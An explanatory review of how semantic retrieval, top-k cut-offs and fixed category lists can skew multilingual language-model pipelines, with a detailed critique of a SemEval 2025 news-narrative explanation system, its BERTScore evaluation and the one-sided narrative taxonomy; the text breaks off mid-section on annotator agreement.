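# Bias from semantic retrieval and category-based prompts in multilingual language-model pipelines, and how to audit it

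## How these pipelines choose what a model sees

Newsrooms, researchers and companies use language models to analyse text in several languages, for example to sort news articles by the story they promote, find earlier fact-checks of a rumour, or answer questions from an archive. The collection is often too large to give to a model whole, and most of it is irrelevant to the question. So engineers build a pipeline, a chain of programs that each pass their output to the next. One step picks a handful of passages whose meaning seems close to the question. A later step gives those passages to a language model, often with a fixed list of categories, and asks for a judgement. Both steps limit what the model has to work with and can favour some languages, viewpoints or framings. In *Improving Narrative Classification and Explanation via Fine Tuned Language Models*, Tyagi, Bouri and Gupta (2025) named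 both steps as possible sources of bias in their own news system and left the testing to future work.

### From a collection to an answer

Search programs of this kind usually split documents into pieces. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes pieces of about 100 tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide gives a default of 800 tokens, with 400 tokens of overlap between neighbouring pieces. Other systems split documents into single sentences. If an article reports a rumour in one sentence and denies it in the next, these systems treat the two sentences as separate candidates and may pick only the rumour.

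An embedding model then turns each piece into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for its meaning. The lists are long: one older OpenAI configuration used 256 numbers per piece. The pipeline computes and stores them in advance. When a query arrives, which may be a user's question or the description of a category, the pipeline embeds that too and compares it with every stored piece. The usual comparison is cosine similarity:

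cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Here q is the query's embedding and d is the piece's. We get q · d by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the products. The length |q| is the square root of the sum of q's squared numbers, and likewise for |d|. If we think of the two lists as arrows, the result is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Choosing texts this way is called semantic retrieval, and its main advantage is that it can match a query to a text that shares none of its words. In OpenAI's example, the query "When did we go to the moon?" has no words in common with a sentence about the first lunar landing in July 1969, yet their cosine similarity is 0.65. A sentence about eating a moon cake shares more words with the query than any other candidate, but its similarity is only 0.28.

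In this invented example, each embedding has two numbers, where a real system would use hundreds. An analyst wants passages that support the claim "Sanctions hurt the countries that impose them". The claim's embedding is (4, 3). Suppose the first number depends mostly on the subject, and the second depends mostly on the language and is higher for English.

| Invented sentence | Supports the claim? | Embedding | Cosine with the query |
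|---|---|---|---|
| "European factories are paying for the sanctions." | Yes | (12, 5) | 63/65 = 0.97 |
| "Ministers will discuss the sanctions on Tuesday." | No | (3, 4) | 24/25 = 0.96 |
| "As sanções prejudicam mais a Europa do que a Rússia." (Portuguese for "Sanctions hurt Europe more than Russia.") | Yes | (5, 0) | 20/25 = 0.80 |

A pipeline passes only the k highest-scoring pieces, called the top-k, to the language model. With k = 2, it passes both English sentences, including the useless one about Tuesday, and leaves out the Portuguese sentence that makes the analyst's point almost word for word.

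Real cut-offs are looser but work the same way. OpenAI's search returns at most 10 results by default, and developers can raise that limit to 50. They can also set a minimum score, though OpenAI warns that a high one may exclude useful pieces. The standard measure of this loss is recall at k, the share of all relevant texts that appear in the top k. Jurafsky and Martin work through a ranking of 25 documents, nine of them relevant. The top five contain three of the nine and the top ten contain five, so a cut-off of ten misses almost half of the relevant documents.

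Many pipelines add a reranker, a second model that reorders the retrieved pieces before the best few go to the language model. A reranker processes the query and each piece together, whereas an embedding model processes them separately. Processing them together is more accurate but far too slow for a whole collection, so the reranker only handles the pieces that the first search found. In the invented example, a reranker that received only the two English sentences could not bring back the Portuguese one.

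How much a reranker helps depends heavily on its training. Goworek, Macmillan-Scott and Özyiğit (2025), in *What Drives Cross-lingual Ranking?*, tested several on search questions and passages in 14 languages. Plain keyword search put the right document in the top ten for 17.3% of queries. A reranker raised that to 83.4% when its training had included wrong documents that looked right. When the same model was trained on randomly chosen wrong documents, the figure was 16.1%, slightly worse than with no reranking. The 83.4% figure overstates how well a deployed system would do, because the researchers added the right document to the candidate list whenever the first search had missed it.

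The last step is the prompt. In the basic form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) described by Jurafsky and Martin, the system retrieves the top-k passages, puts them in a prompt with the question, and calls the language model. The model then writes its answer with the passages as context. In newer versions, the system also decides when to search and which collection to use, but a cut-off still limits which passages reach the model.

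When a pipeline labels texts, the prompt usually also contains a taxonomy, a fixed and often layered list of categories with definitions. Asking the model to reason or label with such a list is called taxonomy-driven prompting. It narrows the possible answers much as top-k narrows the evidence. If the analyst's list has an entry for "sanctions backfire" but none for "sanctions work", the model has no suitable category for an article arguing that sanctions work.

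### One space for many languages

An English query can retrieve the Portuguese sentence only if the embedding model places both languages in the same space. An older method trained separate word embeddings for each language, then computed a transformation to align them. Current models mostly learn from many languages at once. *A Survey on Multilingual Large Language Models* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes how training on mixed-language text, split into word fragments, leads a model to represent similar sentences similarly across languages, even without translations to learn from.

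General training alone doesn't make a model a good search tool. Goworek and colleagues used XLM-R, which had this training in 100 languages, to search the 14-language collection. The right document appeared in the top 100 results for only 1.6% of queries. Further training on pairs of queries and matching documents in different languages raised that share to 77.1%. Developers have to build the shared space, and they build it better for some languages than others.

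One reason is that models train on much more text in some languages than in others. Xu and colleagues report that about 92% of ChatGPT's training text is English and 0.16% is Chinese. Similarity between languages also matters. The survey reports that models match words to their translations with over 80% accuracy for similar languages and under 40% for distant ones. Better models narrow this gap but don't close it. Nomic, the strongest embedding model that Goworek and colleagues tested, still retrieved more of the relevant documents when the query and the document were in related languages.

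Script can matter even within a single language. People often type Russian or Chinese in Latin letters because it is easier on their keyboard. In *Lost in Transliteration*, Chari, Ounis and MacAvaney (2025) romanised search queries but left the documents unchanged. For BGE-M3, a popular multilingual embedding model, a score that rewards ranking the right document near the top fell by 49% for Russian and 97% for Chinese. Some of the Chinese loss is probably unavoidable, since romanised text can drop distinctions that the characters carry, but further training on an even mix of native-script and romanised queries brought the Chinese score back to more than half of its original level and almost closed the Russian gap.

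Names are a harder case because a model has little besides the spelling to go on. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) reports results for *EnsembleLink*, a tool that matches records of the same person or place. The tool's search step left the true record off the shortlist for only 3 of 2,000 North Carolina voters, but it missed a larger share when matching names across languages.

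Language models have similar trouble when answering questions. Gopal, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Same Entity, Different Script*, gave models two names, such as a birth name and a pseudonym, and asked in Marathi whether they belonged to one person. Qwen2.5-7B recognised 35.1% of true matches in Latin letters and 8.5% in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. The model had much of the knowledge it needed for the Devanagari pairs, and its errors came mostly from a misplaced threshold for answering yes. Adding one constant to its yes-or-no score raised its accuracy on these pairs, averaged over matches and non-matches, from about 53% to 88%. The five models in this study have only 2 to 24 billion parameters, so the figures don't carry over directly to the largest current systems.

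Matching between languages is imperfect, and the errors do harm because they are not random. In *SHIFT*, Jang, Hong and colleagues (2026) searched a collection that held every passage in 14 languages, so each English query had 14 correct answers. In one example with the embedding model multilingual-e5-large, ten of the top 14 results were English passages unrelated to the query. Ordinary scores can hide this bias. On speeches from the European Parliament, the same model's top 20 results included 30% of all relevant speeches, but only 9.5% of those in languages other than English.

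Jang and colleagues corrected part of the problem by removing the average offset between languages. For each language, they averaged the difference between the embeddings of passages and their translations, then subtracted that average from every stored text in the language. In the invented example, suppose that Portuguese texts sit on average (0, −3) away from their English versions. Subtracting this moves the Portuguese sentence from (5, 0) to (5, 3) and raises its cosine to 0.99, so the sentence about Tuesday drops out instead. On real collections, the correction raised the average ranking score of multilingual-e5-large from 0.633 to 0.737. Two models from 2025, embeddinggemma-300m and Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, started higher and gained less than 0.01. Either these models already place languages closer together, or subtracting a single average doesn't capture the difference between them.

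Experiments that use only English queries can't distinguish a preference for the query's language from a preference for English. Hong, Jang and colleagues separated the two in *Improving Semantic Proximity in Information Retrieval through Cross-Lingual Alignment* (2026) by using queries in other languages, with each passage available in both English and the query's language. Most of the models they tested ranked unrelated English texts above the right text in the query's own language. In multilingual-e5's results, finding both versions of the right passage meant going down to rank 651 on average for Chinese queries, compared with about 53 for English queries.

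The pattern differed again in Goworek and colleagues' study, where XLM-R and multilingual-E5 strongly favoured the query's language, whereas Nomic's choices were close to even. It is therefore well established that several widely used models are skewed, but the direction and size of the skew depend on the model and the query, and can't be inferred from a model being labelled "multilingual".

### What "bias" refers to

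Researchers use "bias" to mean at least three things. One is unequal accuracy, where a model makes more mistakes in some languages than in others. Xu and colleagues call this "language bias", and the Devanagari result is a clear example.

Another form of bias is skewed selection, where a pipeline passes on texts in one language or from one viewpoint more often than their relevance warrants. This can happen even if the language model is equally good in every language, because the pipeline selects the texts before the model sees them. *SHIFT*'s English results are an example.

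The third is skewed framing, where the answer itself leans towards certain people, opinions or interpretations. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, using questions with many correct answers. For example, a system asked for a famous singer can correctly name either Michael Jackson or Whitney Houston. If it names men nearly every time, fact-checking individual answers won't reveal the pattern.

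Skewed selection and skewed framing are biases in the strict sense, meaning systematic skews in what a pipeline selects or says that relevance or accuracy does not explain. Unequal accuracy is a separate fault that often contributes to the other two but needs a different remedy. For example, improving the language model's Portuguese comprehension would not have recovered the analyst's missing sentence.

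### Why the answer does not reveal the cause

The analyst's finished report on sanctions could cite only English sources for any of several reasons, and it would look the same in each case. The collection may have held little Portuguese text. The embedding model may have scored that text low, the cut-off may have been too tight, or the reranker may have moved it down. Portuguese passages may also have reached the prompt, but the language model did not use them or they fitted no category on the list.

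Retrieval software often doesn't show which passages the model received. According to OpenAI's *File search* guide, the tool returns an answer with citations to files, but includes the retrieved passages only if the developer requests them. Those passages don't include what the cut-off dropped, so someone has to run the search again with a larger k to see it.

Working backwards from the answer is also unreliable, because the steps interact. Kim and colleagues measured bias towards men on a scale where 1 means that every answer names a man. When they connected two language models from 2024 to the same collection and embedding model, the bias rose from 0.52 to 0.62 in Llama 3.1 8B but fell from 0.61 to 0.56 in Llama 3.1 70B.

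The language model itself can also favor some languages over others. *Where's Waldo?* (2026) tested whether models cite the document in the query's language because its embedding is closer to the query. For Llama-3.1, Qwen-3 and Aya-Expanse, the difference in similarity did not reliably predict which document was cited. Models might therefore cite languages unevenly even if retrieval treated them equally.

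Changing one step while keeping the others fixed does work. *The Cross-Lingual Cost* (2025) did this for a mixed Arabic and English collection by forcing the search to return ten passages in each language. Retrieval accuracy rose by 3–5% with BGE-M3 and by about 20% with M-E5, another embedding model. The embedding models had not changed, so they could already find the relevant passages, but competition between the languages had kept those passages out of the results.

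A bias audit is a planned measurement of such skews, with stated groups, metrics and comparisons. An adversarial test deliberately changes the input to find where a system fails. For example, Chari and colleagues rewrote queries in Latin letters, and *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) uses 3,610 questions that contain a false premise, a mistaken belief or an irrelevant sentence.

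## A system that explains narratives in news in five languages

Tyagi, Bouri and Gupta entered their news system, bbStar, in a 2025 contest run by SemEval, a yearly series in which teams write programs for the same language task and the organisers score the results. *SemEval 2025 Task 10* (Piskorski, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest. The articles covered climate change or the war in Ukraine and came in Bulgarian, English, Hindi, Portuguese and Russian. Media analysts wrote a two-level taxonomy of narratives for each topic. For example, the narrative "Discrediting Ukraine" includes the sub-narrative "Ukraine is a puppet of the West".

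bbStar took part in two of the three tasks. In classification, a program assigns every sub-narrative that fits an article. In explanation, it receives an article together with its dominant narrative, which is the one that annotators thought best conveyed the author's intent, and usually a sub-narrative too. It then writes up to 80 words on why these labels fit. One of the organisers' examples is an article about Western concert halls dropping Russian musicians. Its label is "The West is Russophobic", and the annotator justified this in one sentence about the cancelling of Russian culture.

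bbStar uses semantic retrieval for the explanation task. The organisers supplied the labels, so mistakes by bbStar's own classifier could not affect its explanation scores. In everyday use, nobody would check the labels first, so those mistakes would affect the explanations.

### From article to explanation

bbStar starts by splitting the article at full stops. It embeds each sentence with text-embedding-ada-002, an OpenAI model from 2022, and deletes the article from its database once the search is over.

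The search uses the dominant narrative as its query and keeps the five sentences with the highest cosine similarity. bbStar then searches again with the sub-narrative as the query and adds every sentence that scores higher than the fifth sentence did in the first search.

Tyagi and colleagues argue that this moving threshold avoids an arbitrary cut-off. It adapts to the article, but the number five is still arbitrary, and applying the threshold means comparing scores from two different queries. If a sub-narrative is worded more like ordinary news prose than its parent narrative, most sentences will score higher against it, and the second search will add many of them. With another pair of labels, the second search might add none.

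The system sends the selected sentences to GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, using a prompt based on the ReACT ("reasoning and acting") method. The prompt has parts named Thought, Action, Observation and Conclusion. The model picks out the central claims, looks for claims that support the dominant narrative, and then does the same for the sub-narrative. In Tyagi and colleagues' example, the label is "Hidden plots by secret schemes of powerful groups". The model looks for mentions of globalists or environmentalists manipulating the public, finds a claim that globalists start fires on purpose, and concludes that the label fits.

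The taxonomy is in the Action part of the prompt, as a table that gives each narrative and sub-narrative a definition, examples and distinguishing details. Tyagi and colleagues also tried placing the table among the general instructions. They found the explanations more reliable with the table under Action, but gave no figures for that comparison.

### Searching with the label

When bbStar searches for "Sanctions imposed by Western countries will backfire", it finds sentences close in meaning to that claim, but it doesn't search for sentences against it. The prompt is also biased toward the claim, because none of its steps tells the model to check whether the article rejects the claim or whether another label would fit better. The search always returns five sentences, however poor the match, so even a wrong label comes with apparent evidence.

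These are untested inferences from the design. The design suits the contest, which asked only for a justification, but it becomes risky when an analyst reads the explanation as a summary of the article or as a check that the label is right.

Suppose a classifier has given the following article the label "Negative Consequences for the West" and the sub-narrative about sanctions backfiring. The article and the similarity scores are invented.

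| Sentence | Bearing on the label | Similarity to dominant narrative | Similarity to sub-narrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Western ministers met on Tuesday to review the sanctions against Russia." | Neutral | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| 2. "Outside, party leader Jan Novak said the sanctions were ruining Western industry." | For | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 3. "Europe, he told the crowd, faced decades of decline." | For | 0.85 | 0.80 |
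| 4. "Families in the West were already paying the price." | For | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 5. "Factories would close and jobs would go." | For | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 6. "Official figures do not bear this out." | Against | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| 7. "Steel exports rose by 6% last year, and the local mill hired 200 people." | Against | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 8. "The central bank expects the sanctions to do far more damage to Russia." | Against | 0.80 | 0.85 |

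The search for the dominant narrative returns sentences 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, in that order. Sentence 1 is fifth, so its score of 0.81 becomes the threshold. Sentences 1, 2 and 8 score above 0.81 against the sub-narrative. Sentences 1 and 2 were already retrieved, so bbStar adds only sentence 8.

GPT-4o therefore receives six of the article's eight sentences. The two left out say that Novak is wrong and give the figures, so only one of the three sentences that count against the label remains. GPT-4o might then write that the article portrays sanctions as ruinous for Western industry, families and jobs. The sentences it received would fully support that summary, but it would mislead readers about the article.

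Sentence 8 was selected because it repeats the label's vocabulary. Cosine similarity responds strongly to subject matter, so a rebuttal that restates the claim may well rank high. Using the label as the query therefore does not exclude all contrary evidence. The rebuttals most likely to be missed are those that use different words, such as a statistic, or that only make sense after the previous sentence, such as "Official figures do not bear this out". How many are missed would depend on how journalists phrase their objections, which may differ between languages and outlets.

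Splitting also loses attribution. Sentences 4 and 5 are Novak's opinions, but neither contains "he said", so outside the article they could read as the reporter's own findings.

A newer model would probably notice more of this than GPT-4o, especially since sentence 8 is a hint that the article has another side. It still could not quote sentences 6 and 7.

### How BERTScore grades an explanation

The organisers graded explanations with BERTScore, which compares a program's text with a reference text written by a person. A language model called BERT turns each token of both texts into an embedding that reflects the words around it. BERTScore then matches each token with the most similar token in the other text. *Instructor-Worker Large Language Model System for Policy Recommendation* (2025), which used the measure for texts about air quality during the Los Angeles wildfires, gives these formulas:

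P = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ sᵢⱼ

R = (1/n) Σⱼ maxᵢ sᵢⱼ

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here m is the number of tokens in the program's text, n is the number in the reference, and sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between token i of the program's text and token j of the reference. The precision P is low if the program wrote things that the reference lacks, and the recall R is low if it left out things that the reference contains.

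Suppose the program writes "sanctions hurt" and the reference is "sanctions harm Europe". If "sanctions" matches "sanctions" at 0.9, "hurt" matches "harm" at 0.8, and the best match for "Europe" is 0.4, then precision is 0.85, recall is 0.70 and F1 is about 0.77.

BERTScore measures only how close an explanation is to the reference, without using the article, and the contest's references are one-sided on purpose. Annotators had to explain why they had chosen the dominant narrative, using evidence that supported it. If an explanation of the invented article added "but official figures contradict him", it would describe the article better, but its precision would drop because several of the added tokens would have no good match in the reference. BERTScore therefore can't show that a system leaves out contrary evidence, and the omission may even raise the score.

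Annotators highlighted every passage that supported the dominant narrative but had no label for passages that went against it. A team that wanted to measure one-sidedness on this collection would have to label the opposing passages itself.

Other successful teams also steered their explanations towards the narrative label. WordWiz, which finished in the top two in every language, removed irrelevant sentences from its training examples. Its system then generated three candidate explanations for each article and kept the one most relevant to the narrative.

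### What the search added

Tyagi and colleagues ran bbStar in three set-ups: with the ReACT prompt alone, with the taxonomy added, and with both the taxonomy and the sentence search. The full version's scores match its official results, so they can be compared with those of the organisers' baseline, which gave Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, the whole article and a short instruction.

| Language | Prompt alone | With taxonomy | With taxonomy and search | Organisers' baseline | Official rank | Test articles |
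|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian | 0.602 | 0.611 | 0.672 | 0.634 | 3rd of 6 | 79 |
| English | 0.618 | 0.629 | 0.691 | 0.667 | 12th of 17 | 68 |
| Hindi | 0.631 | 0.660 | 0.727 | 0.670 | 3rd of 5 | 40 |
| Portuguese | 0.653 | 0.690 | 0.719 | 0.680 | 3rd of 7 | 83 |
| Russian | 0.625 | 0.637 | 0.664 | 0.644 | 5th of 7 | 56 |

The search raised the score in all five languages. bbStar's third-place finishes look less impressive given how few teams competed and that some of them scored zero, but it beat the baseline in every language.

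It is harder to say what the improvement means. With the prompt alone, GPT-4o scored lower than the smaller Phi-3 in every language, and adding the taxonomy raised it above Phi-3 only in Portuguese. GPT-4o is a much more capable model, so it probably scored lower because its explanations looked less like the annotators', not because it understood the articles less well. The winning English result fits this explanation, since that team scored 0.750 by fine-tuning PEGASUS, a summarising model from 2020, on the organisers' examples. BERTScore can't show whether the search helped bbStar find better evidence or whether a handful of sentences on one theme simply led GPT-4o to write something closer to the annotators' brief justifications.

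The size of the gains is also easy to misread. *BERTScore* (2019), which introduced the measure, notes that scores fall in a narrow range in practice. It therefore rescales each score to (score − b) / (1 − b), where b is the average score of a million random sentence pairs in the same language. bbStar's scores all lie between 0.60 and 0.73, which suggests that nobody rescaled them. If b were 0.6 for Hindi, the search would have raised the rescaled Hindi score from 0.15 to 0.32, a much larger gain than in the raw scores.

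### Why Hindi gained more than Russian

The search added 0.067 in Hindi, about 0.06 each in Bulgarian and English, 0.029 in Portuguese and 0.027 in Russian. These figures are not enough to conclude that retrieval works badly in Russian.

Differences in b between languages are not enough to explain the gap. If b were 0.6 for Russian, it would have to be about 0.01 for Hindi to make the two gains equal, which is hardly plausible. Chance is a more serious worry, since there were only 40 Hindi and 56 Russian test articles and Tyagi and colleagues gave no margins of error.

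The references also differed in length, averaging 17 tokens in Russian, 42 in Hindi and 51 in Portuguese. If bbStar wrote explanations of similar length in every language, many of its Russian words would have had nothing to match, and precision would have stayed low whatever the search found. But reference length can't fully explain the small gain in Russian, because Portuguese had the longest references and gained almost as little.

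Some possible causes lie in the design itself, including how the system splits articles into sentences. Hindi sentences often end in a danda, a vertical stroke (।), instead of a full stop. If bbStar's code looked only for full stops, a Hindi article could have reached the search as one or two huge pieces, and the "five closest sentences" would have been the entire text. GPT-4o would then have seen all eight sentences of the invented article in Hindi but only six in English, which would have favored Hindi.

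The results give some reason to doubt that this happened often, because Hindi had the largest gain, and a search that returned whole articles should have changed little. Some of the Hindi sites may use full stops, or the code may have recognised the danda. Anyone reusing the design can check this by counting the pieces that a few Hindi articles are split into. English has a milder version of the problem, since abbreviations such as "U.S." contain full stops that don't end a sentence.

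The language of the labels is another possible source of bias. Piskorski and colleagues print the taxonomy in English, and their baseline used one English prompt for all five languages. bbStar's queries were therefore probably in English as well, although Tyagi and colleagues don't say so. Even with English queries, English texts mostly can't crowd out the rest, because bbStar searches one article at a time and all the candidates are usually in the same language. If every sentence in a Russian article scored 0.1 lower than its English translation would, the same five sentences would still rank highest.

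The sentences could still be ranked in the wrong order. If ada-002 represents Russian less precisely than English, it might rank a vague sentence about the West above a concrete one about sanctions. A sentence might also rank too high because it contains a name or quotation in Latin letters. Nobody has measured either effect in bbStar.

### The classifier's zero

bbStar's official classification score was 0.000 in English and in Hindi, the only two languages in which it appears in the ranking. The organisers scored classification with a different F1, which combines the share of a program's labels that are right with the share of the right labels that it found. They calculated it for each article and took the average. Random guessing got 0.013 in English, so a zero looks more like a faulty submission than poor judgement. Tyagi and colleagues don't mention the zero.

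Tyagi and colleagues report scores that they compiled after the contest, 0.467 for narratives and 0.217 for sub-narratives. The official ranking used sub-narratives, so 0.217 is the score to compare with the best English system's 0.438. The comparison is rough, because they don't specify which articles they used or how they averaged the scores.

The later figures come from a two-stage classifier. A fine-tuned BERT model proposes narratives. GPT-4o then reads the article with those proposals and the taxonomy, removes the narratives that don't fit, and picks sub-narratives for the rest. Tyagi and colleagues tuned BERT to propose too many labels rather than too few, since GPT-4o could delete the wrong ones. The combination did much better than GPT-4o alone, which scored 0.251 for narratives. Nearly all of the improvement was on climate articles, where the score rose from 0.227 to 0.600. On articles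 about the war in Ukraine, it rose only from 0.301 to 0.326.

The weak point is the BERT model that Tyagi and colleagues chose, bert-base-uncased, which was trained on English. It breaks most Russian and Hindi words into single letters or short fragments, and it strips the accents from Portuguese. Fine-tuning on the contest's articles would have taught it something about the other four languages, but it started with very little knowledge of them. If BERT misses more narratives in Hindi than in English, GPT-4o's better Hindi can't recover them, because at this stage GPT-4o only filters BERT's proposals. The reported scores are split by topic, not by language, so this too remains a suspicion.

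Multilingual alternatives were available. Blombach, Dang and colleagues (2025) tried several methods in *Narrlangen at SemEval-2025 Task 10*, including one based on sentence similarity, and got their best results by fine-tuning a multilingual model. Their official scores were 0.344 in English, 0.385 in Hindi and 0.405 in Russian, so a classifier of this kind need not do worse outside English.

### Letting similar articles choose the label

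bbStar uses retrieval to explain a label. Younus and Qureshi (2025), in *nlptuducd at SemEval-2025 Task 10*, used it to choose the label in the first place, for English articles only. Their system embeds a new article and finds the two most similar articles in the labelled training set. A second embedding model decides which of the two tells the more similar story, and the system copies that article's labels.

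The score was 0.226, far above random guessing but only 19th in English. Retrieving more articles lowered it, to 0.183 with three and 0.178 with four. In one mistake that Younus and Qureshi print, the system applied the label "Russia is the Victim" to an article about a quarrel in the European Parliament, where some members called for an end to arms shipments to Ukraine. The annotators did not find that viewpoint in the article. A report about people who oppose aid to Ukraine probably resembles an article that promotes Russia's side, since both mention the same people, places and events, so the system attributed that side's viewpoint to the report.

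The second embedding model may have contributed. Hatzel and Biemann (2024), in *Story Embeddings*, built it for fiction, so that retellings of the same story would end up close together. This helps with recognising a plot, but the model may also place newspaper reports of the same event close together when their slants are opposite, and a narrative classifier has to distinguish those reports.

### Giving the model the whole article

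News articles are short enough to fit into a prompt, so a system for this task doesn't need sentence retrieval. Fraile-Hernández, Peñas and Giedemann (2026), in *Zero-shot narrative detection in social messaging*, gave models the full article and the category descriptions, with no training examples. They tested Granite-3.3, Exaone-3.5, Gemma-3 and Calme-2.4 (the largest), which are open models with 2 to 78 billion parameters. Each model classified every English test article five times, and a label counted if it appeared in at least 11 of the 20 answers. This method scored 0.509 for narratives and 0.400 for sub-narratives, while the best trained system in their comparison scored 0.627 and 0.463.

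These classification scores show that a pipeline can do reasonably well on this material without dropping any sentences. They don't measure the quality of explanations, so they can't show whether bbStar's would improve without the search. Keeping every sentence means that any rebuttal in an article reaches the model, though the model can still overlook it. It doesn't remove any slant in the category list.

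Gaps between languages also remain. Fraile-Hernández and colleagues ran Calme once on 32 to 35 articles in each of the other four languages. With the original articles and the human-written category descriptions, its narrative scores were 0.598 in Russian, 0.530 in Portuguese, 0.512 in Bulgarian and 0.410 in Hindi. Translating the Russian articles into English lowered the Russian score to 0.443. When the prompt contained only the category titles, the same translation raised the score from 0.538 to 0.669.

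Swings like that make a single run on about 30 articles weak evidence. Russian came first and Hindi last in this test, but bbStar's explanations scored highest in Hindi and lowest in Russian. The two studies used different models, tasks and measures, and any of these could have reversed the order.

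## The category list, who wrote it and what changes when it is reworded

Every team in the SemEval contest had to choose from the same category list, whether its program retrieved sentences or gave the model whole articles. The list therefore limits every result from the contest, including bbStar's. If an article promotes a claim that isn't on the list, even a program that understood the article perfectly could only label the claim "Other".

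### What the list can name

Nikolaidis, Stefanovitch and colleagues (2025) built the list in *PolyNarrative* from two older ones, one of pro-Russian claims about the war and one of claims that deny climate change. They then asked media analysts to add, split, merge and reword entries, drawing on the analysts' experience of monitoring the news. They phrased sub-narratives as concrete claims where possible, such as "Renewable energy is dangerous", and used a general heading where the arguments varied too much.

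| Topic | Narrative | Sub-narratives | Articles it dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | Discrediting Ukraine | 8 | 277 |
| War | Discrediting the West, Diplomacy | 6 | 218 |
| War | Praise of Russia | 5 | 202 |
| War | Amplifying war-related fears | 4 | 175 |
| War | Blaming the war on others rather than the invader | 2 | 83 |
| War | Speculating war outcomes | 3 | 63 |
| War | Russia is the Victim | 3 | 54 |
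| War | Distrust towards Media | 2 | 33 |
| War | Negative Consequences for the West | 2 | 28 |
| War | Hidden plots by secret schemes of powerful groups | 0 | 18 |
| War | Overpraising the West | 3 | 13 |
| Climate | Amplifying Climate Fears | 4 | 213 |
| Climate | Criticism of institutions and authorities | 4 | 92 |
| Climate | Criticism of climate policies | 3 | 53 |
| Climate | Criticism of climate movement | 3 | 48 |
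| Climate | Downplaying climate change | 8 | 42 |
| Climate | Hidden plots by secret schemes of powerful groups | 2 | 30 |
| Climate | Questioning the measurements and science | 4 | 18 |
| Climate | Controversy about green technologies | 4 | 16 |
| Climate | Climate change is beneficial | 2 | 3 |
| Climate | Green policies are geopolitical instruments | 2 | 2 |

The last column counts articles from the explanation task. Each topic also has an "Other" label for articles that contain none of its narratives, and annotators could choose "Other" within a narrative if none of its sub-narratives fit.

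The war list covers one side's claims in far more detail than the other's. By a rough count, 28 of its 38 sub-narratives criticise Ukraine or the West, predict trouble for them, or take Russia's side. Five praise the West or predict Russian losses, such as "Russian army is collapsing". The other five, mostly fears of a wider war, are harder to place. The list has labels for claims that Ukraine or the West is the aggressor, that Western and Ukrainian media can't be trusted, and that sanctions backfire. It has no labels for claims that Russia is the aggressor, that Russian media can't be trusted, or that sanctions work.

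Some of the names also include a judgment. "Overpraising the West" implies that the praise is undeserved, while "Praise of Russia" leaves that open. "Blaming the war on others rather than the invader" implies that the invader started the war. That is correct, but a model with this name in its prompt is doing more than recording what an article claims.

For climate, the imbalance is mostly in how finely the categories are divided. "Amplifying Climate Fears" is the dominant narrative in 213 of the 517 climate articles, and 136 of those share one sub-narrative, "Amplifying existing fears of global warming". "Downplaying climate change" is dominant in only 42 articles but has eight sub-narratives, including "Ice is not melting" and "Climate cycles are natural". An analyst could use these labels to follow shifts in climate denial quite closely, but most alarming coverage would get the same label.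 The analyst would also find it hard to separate exaggerated warnings from accurate ones.

The organisers acknowledge that the taxonomies "focus on narratives of interest to media analysts in Western institutions" and do not cover the whole discourse (Piskorski and colleagues). They add that other valid lists are possible, and that labelling a claim doesn't mean it is false (Nikolaidis and colleagues).

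The imbalance makes sense for an analyst looking for Russian disinformation, but it can mislead someone comparing outlets. Suppose someone runs 100 articles from a Russian state outlet and 100 from a Ukrainian one through the same classifier, and both outlets try equally hard to persuade. Most of the Russian articles would receive specific labels, while many of the Ukrainian ones would end up in "Other". A chart of the results would seem to show that only the Russian outlet promotes narratives.

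Fraile-Hernández and colleagues also tested their models on a dataset that avoids part of this problem. Dipromats 2024 contains tweets by diplomats from China, Russia, the European Union and the United States. Each of the four has its own list of up to six narratives, so Western governments' messages have labels too. However, the four cannot be compared directly, because a model sorts each one's tweets into different categories.

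### How the organisers chose the articles

The organisers first ran keyword searches in every language, mostly in Europe Media Monitor, a large news aggregator. They then used BART-large-MNLI, a language model, to score how well each article's title and first 300 characters matched a second set of phrases, such as "Climate hoax". The model received no training examples for these phrases, which is called zero-shot classification. Another classifier scored how strongly each article used persuasion techniques. For climate articles in the four languages other than Hindi, Nikolaidis and colleagues also used a classifier that detects climate denial. The organisers combined the scores to rank the articles, filtered out short ones, and reviewed the rest by hand.

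This is a sensible way to find examples for training and testing, but the resulting collection can't be used to estimate how common a narrative is. Piskorski and colleagues warn that the collection is not balanced and does not represent any country's media.

The method also hides gaps in the list. Many of the search phrases correspond to entries on the list, so the search was less likely to retrieve an article promoting an unlisted claim. A small share of "Other" labels in this collection would therefore be weak evidence that the list is complete.

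Scoring only the opening of each article has a similar effect. Nikolaidis and colleagues point out that the claim about sanctions backfiring might appear in a short paragraph at the end of an opinion piece on military matters. The BART score would miss such an article, although the persuasion score might still pick it up. A classifier tested on this collection has therefore probably been tested more on open claims than on buried ones.

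The selection may not have worked equally well in every language. BART was trained mainly on English text, and Piskorski and colleagues describe no translation before this step, so its scores were probably less reliable for Bulgarian, Hindi and Russian. The reviewers could reject irrelevant articles but were unlikely to see good ones that had ranked too low. The organisers also found too few suitable texts in Hindi and Portuguese, so they added sources for those languages, including the Indian site OpIndia and Portuguese political websites known for controversial opinion pieces. If a model behaves differently in Portuguese and Bulgarian, the reason may be the type of outlet rather than the language.

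Choosing articles by outlet and date is better for studying how much each side promotes a claim. *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (2026) does this for the war in Ukraine, with 246,229 articles published between February 2022 and August 2024 by 11 outlets in Russia, Ukraine, the United States, the United Kingdom and China. It includes state-affiliated media from both Russia and Ukraine. An analyst could apply the SemEval list to this corpus and read the articles labelled "Other" to find categories the list lacks.

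### How far the annotators agreed

Two annotators labelled each article paragraph by paragraph, and a curator settled the final labels. The organisers measured the annotators' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

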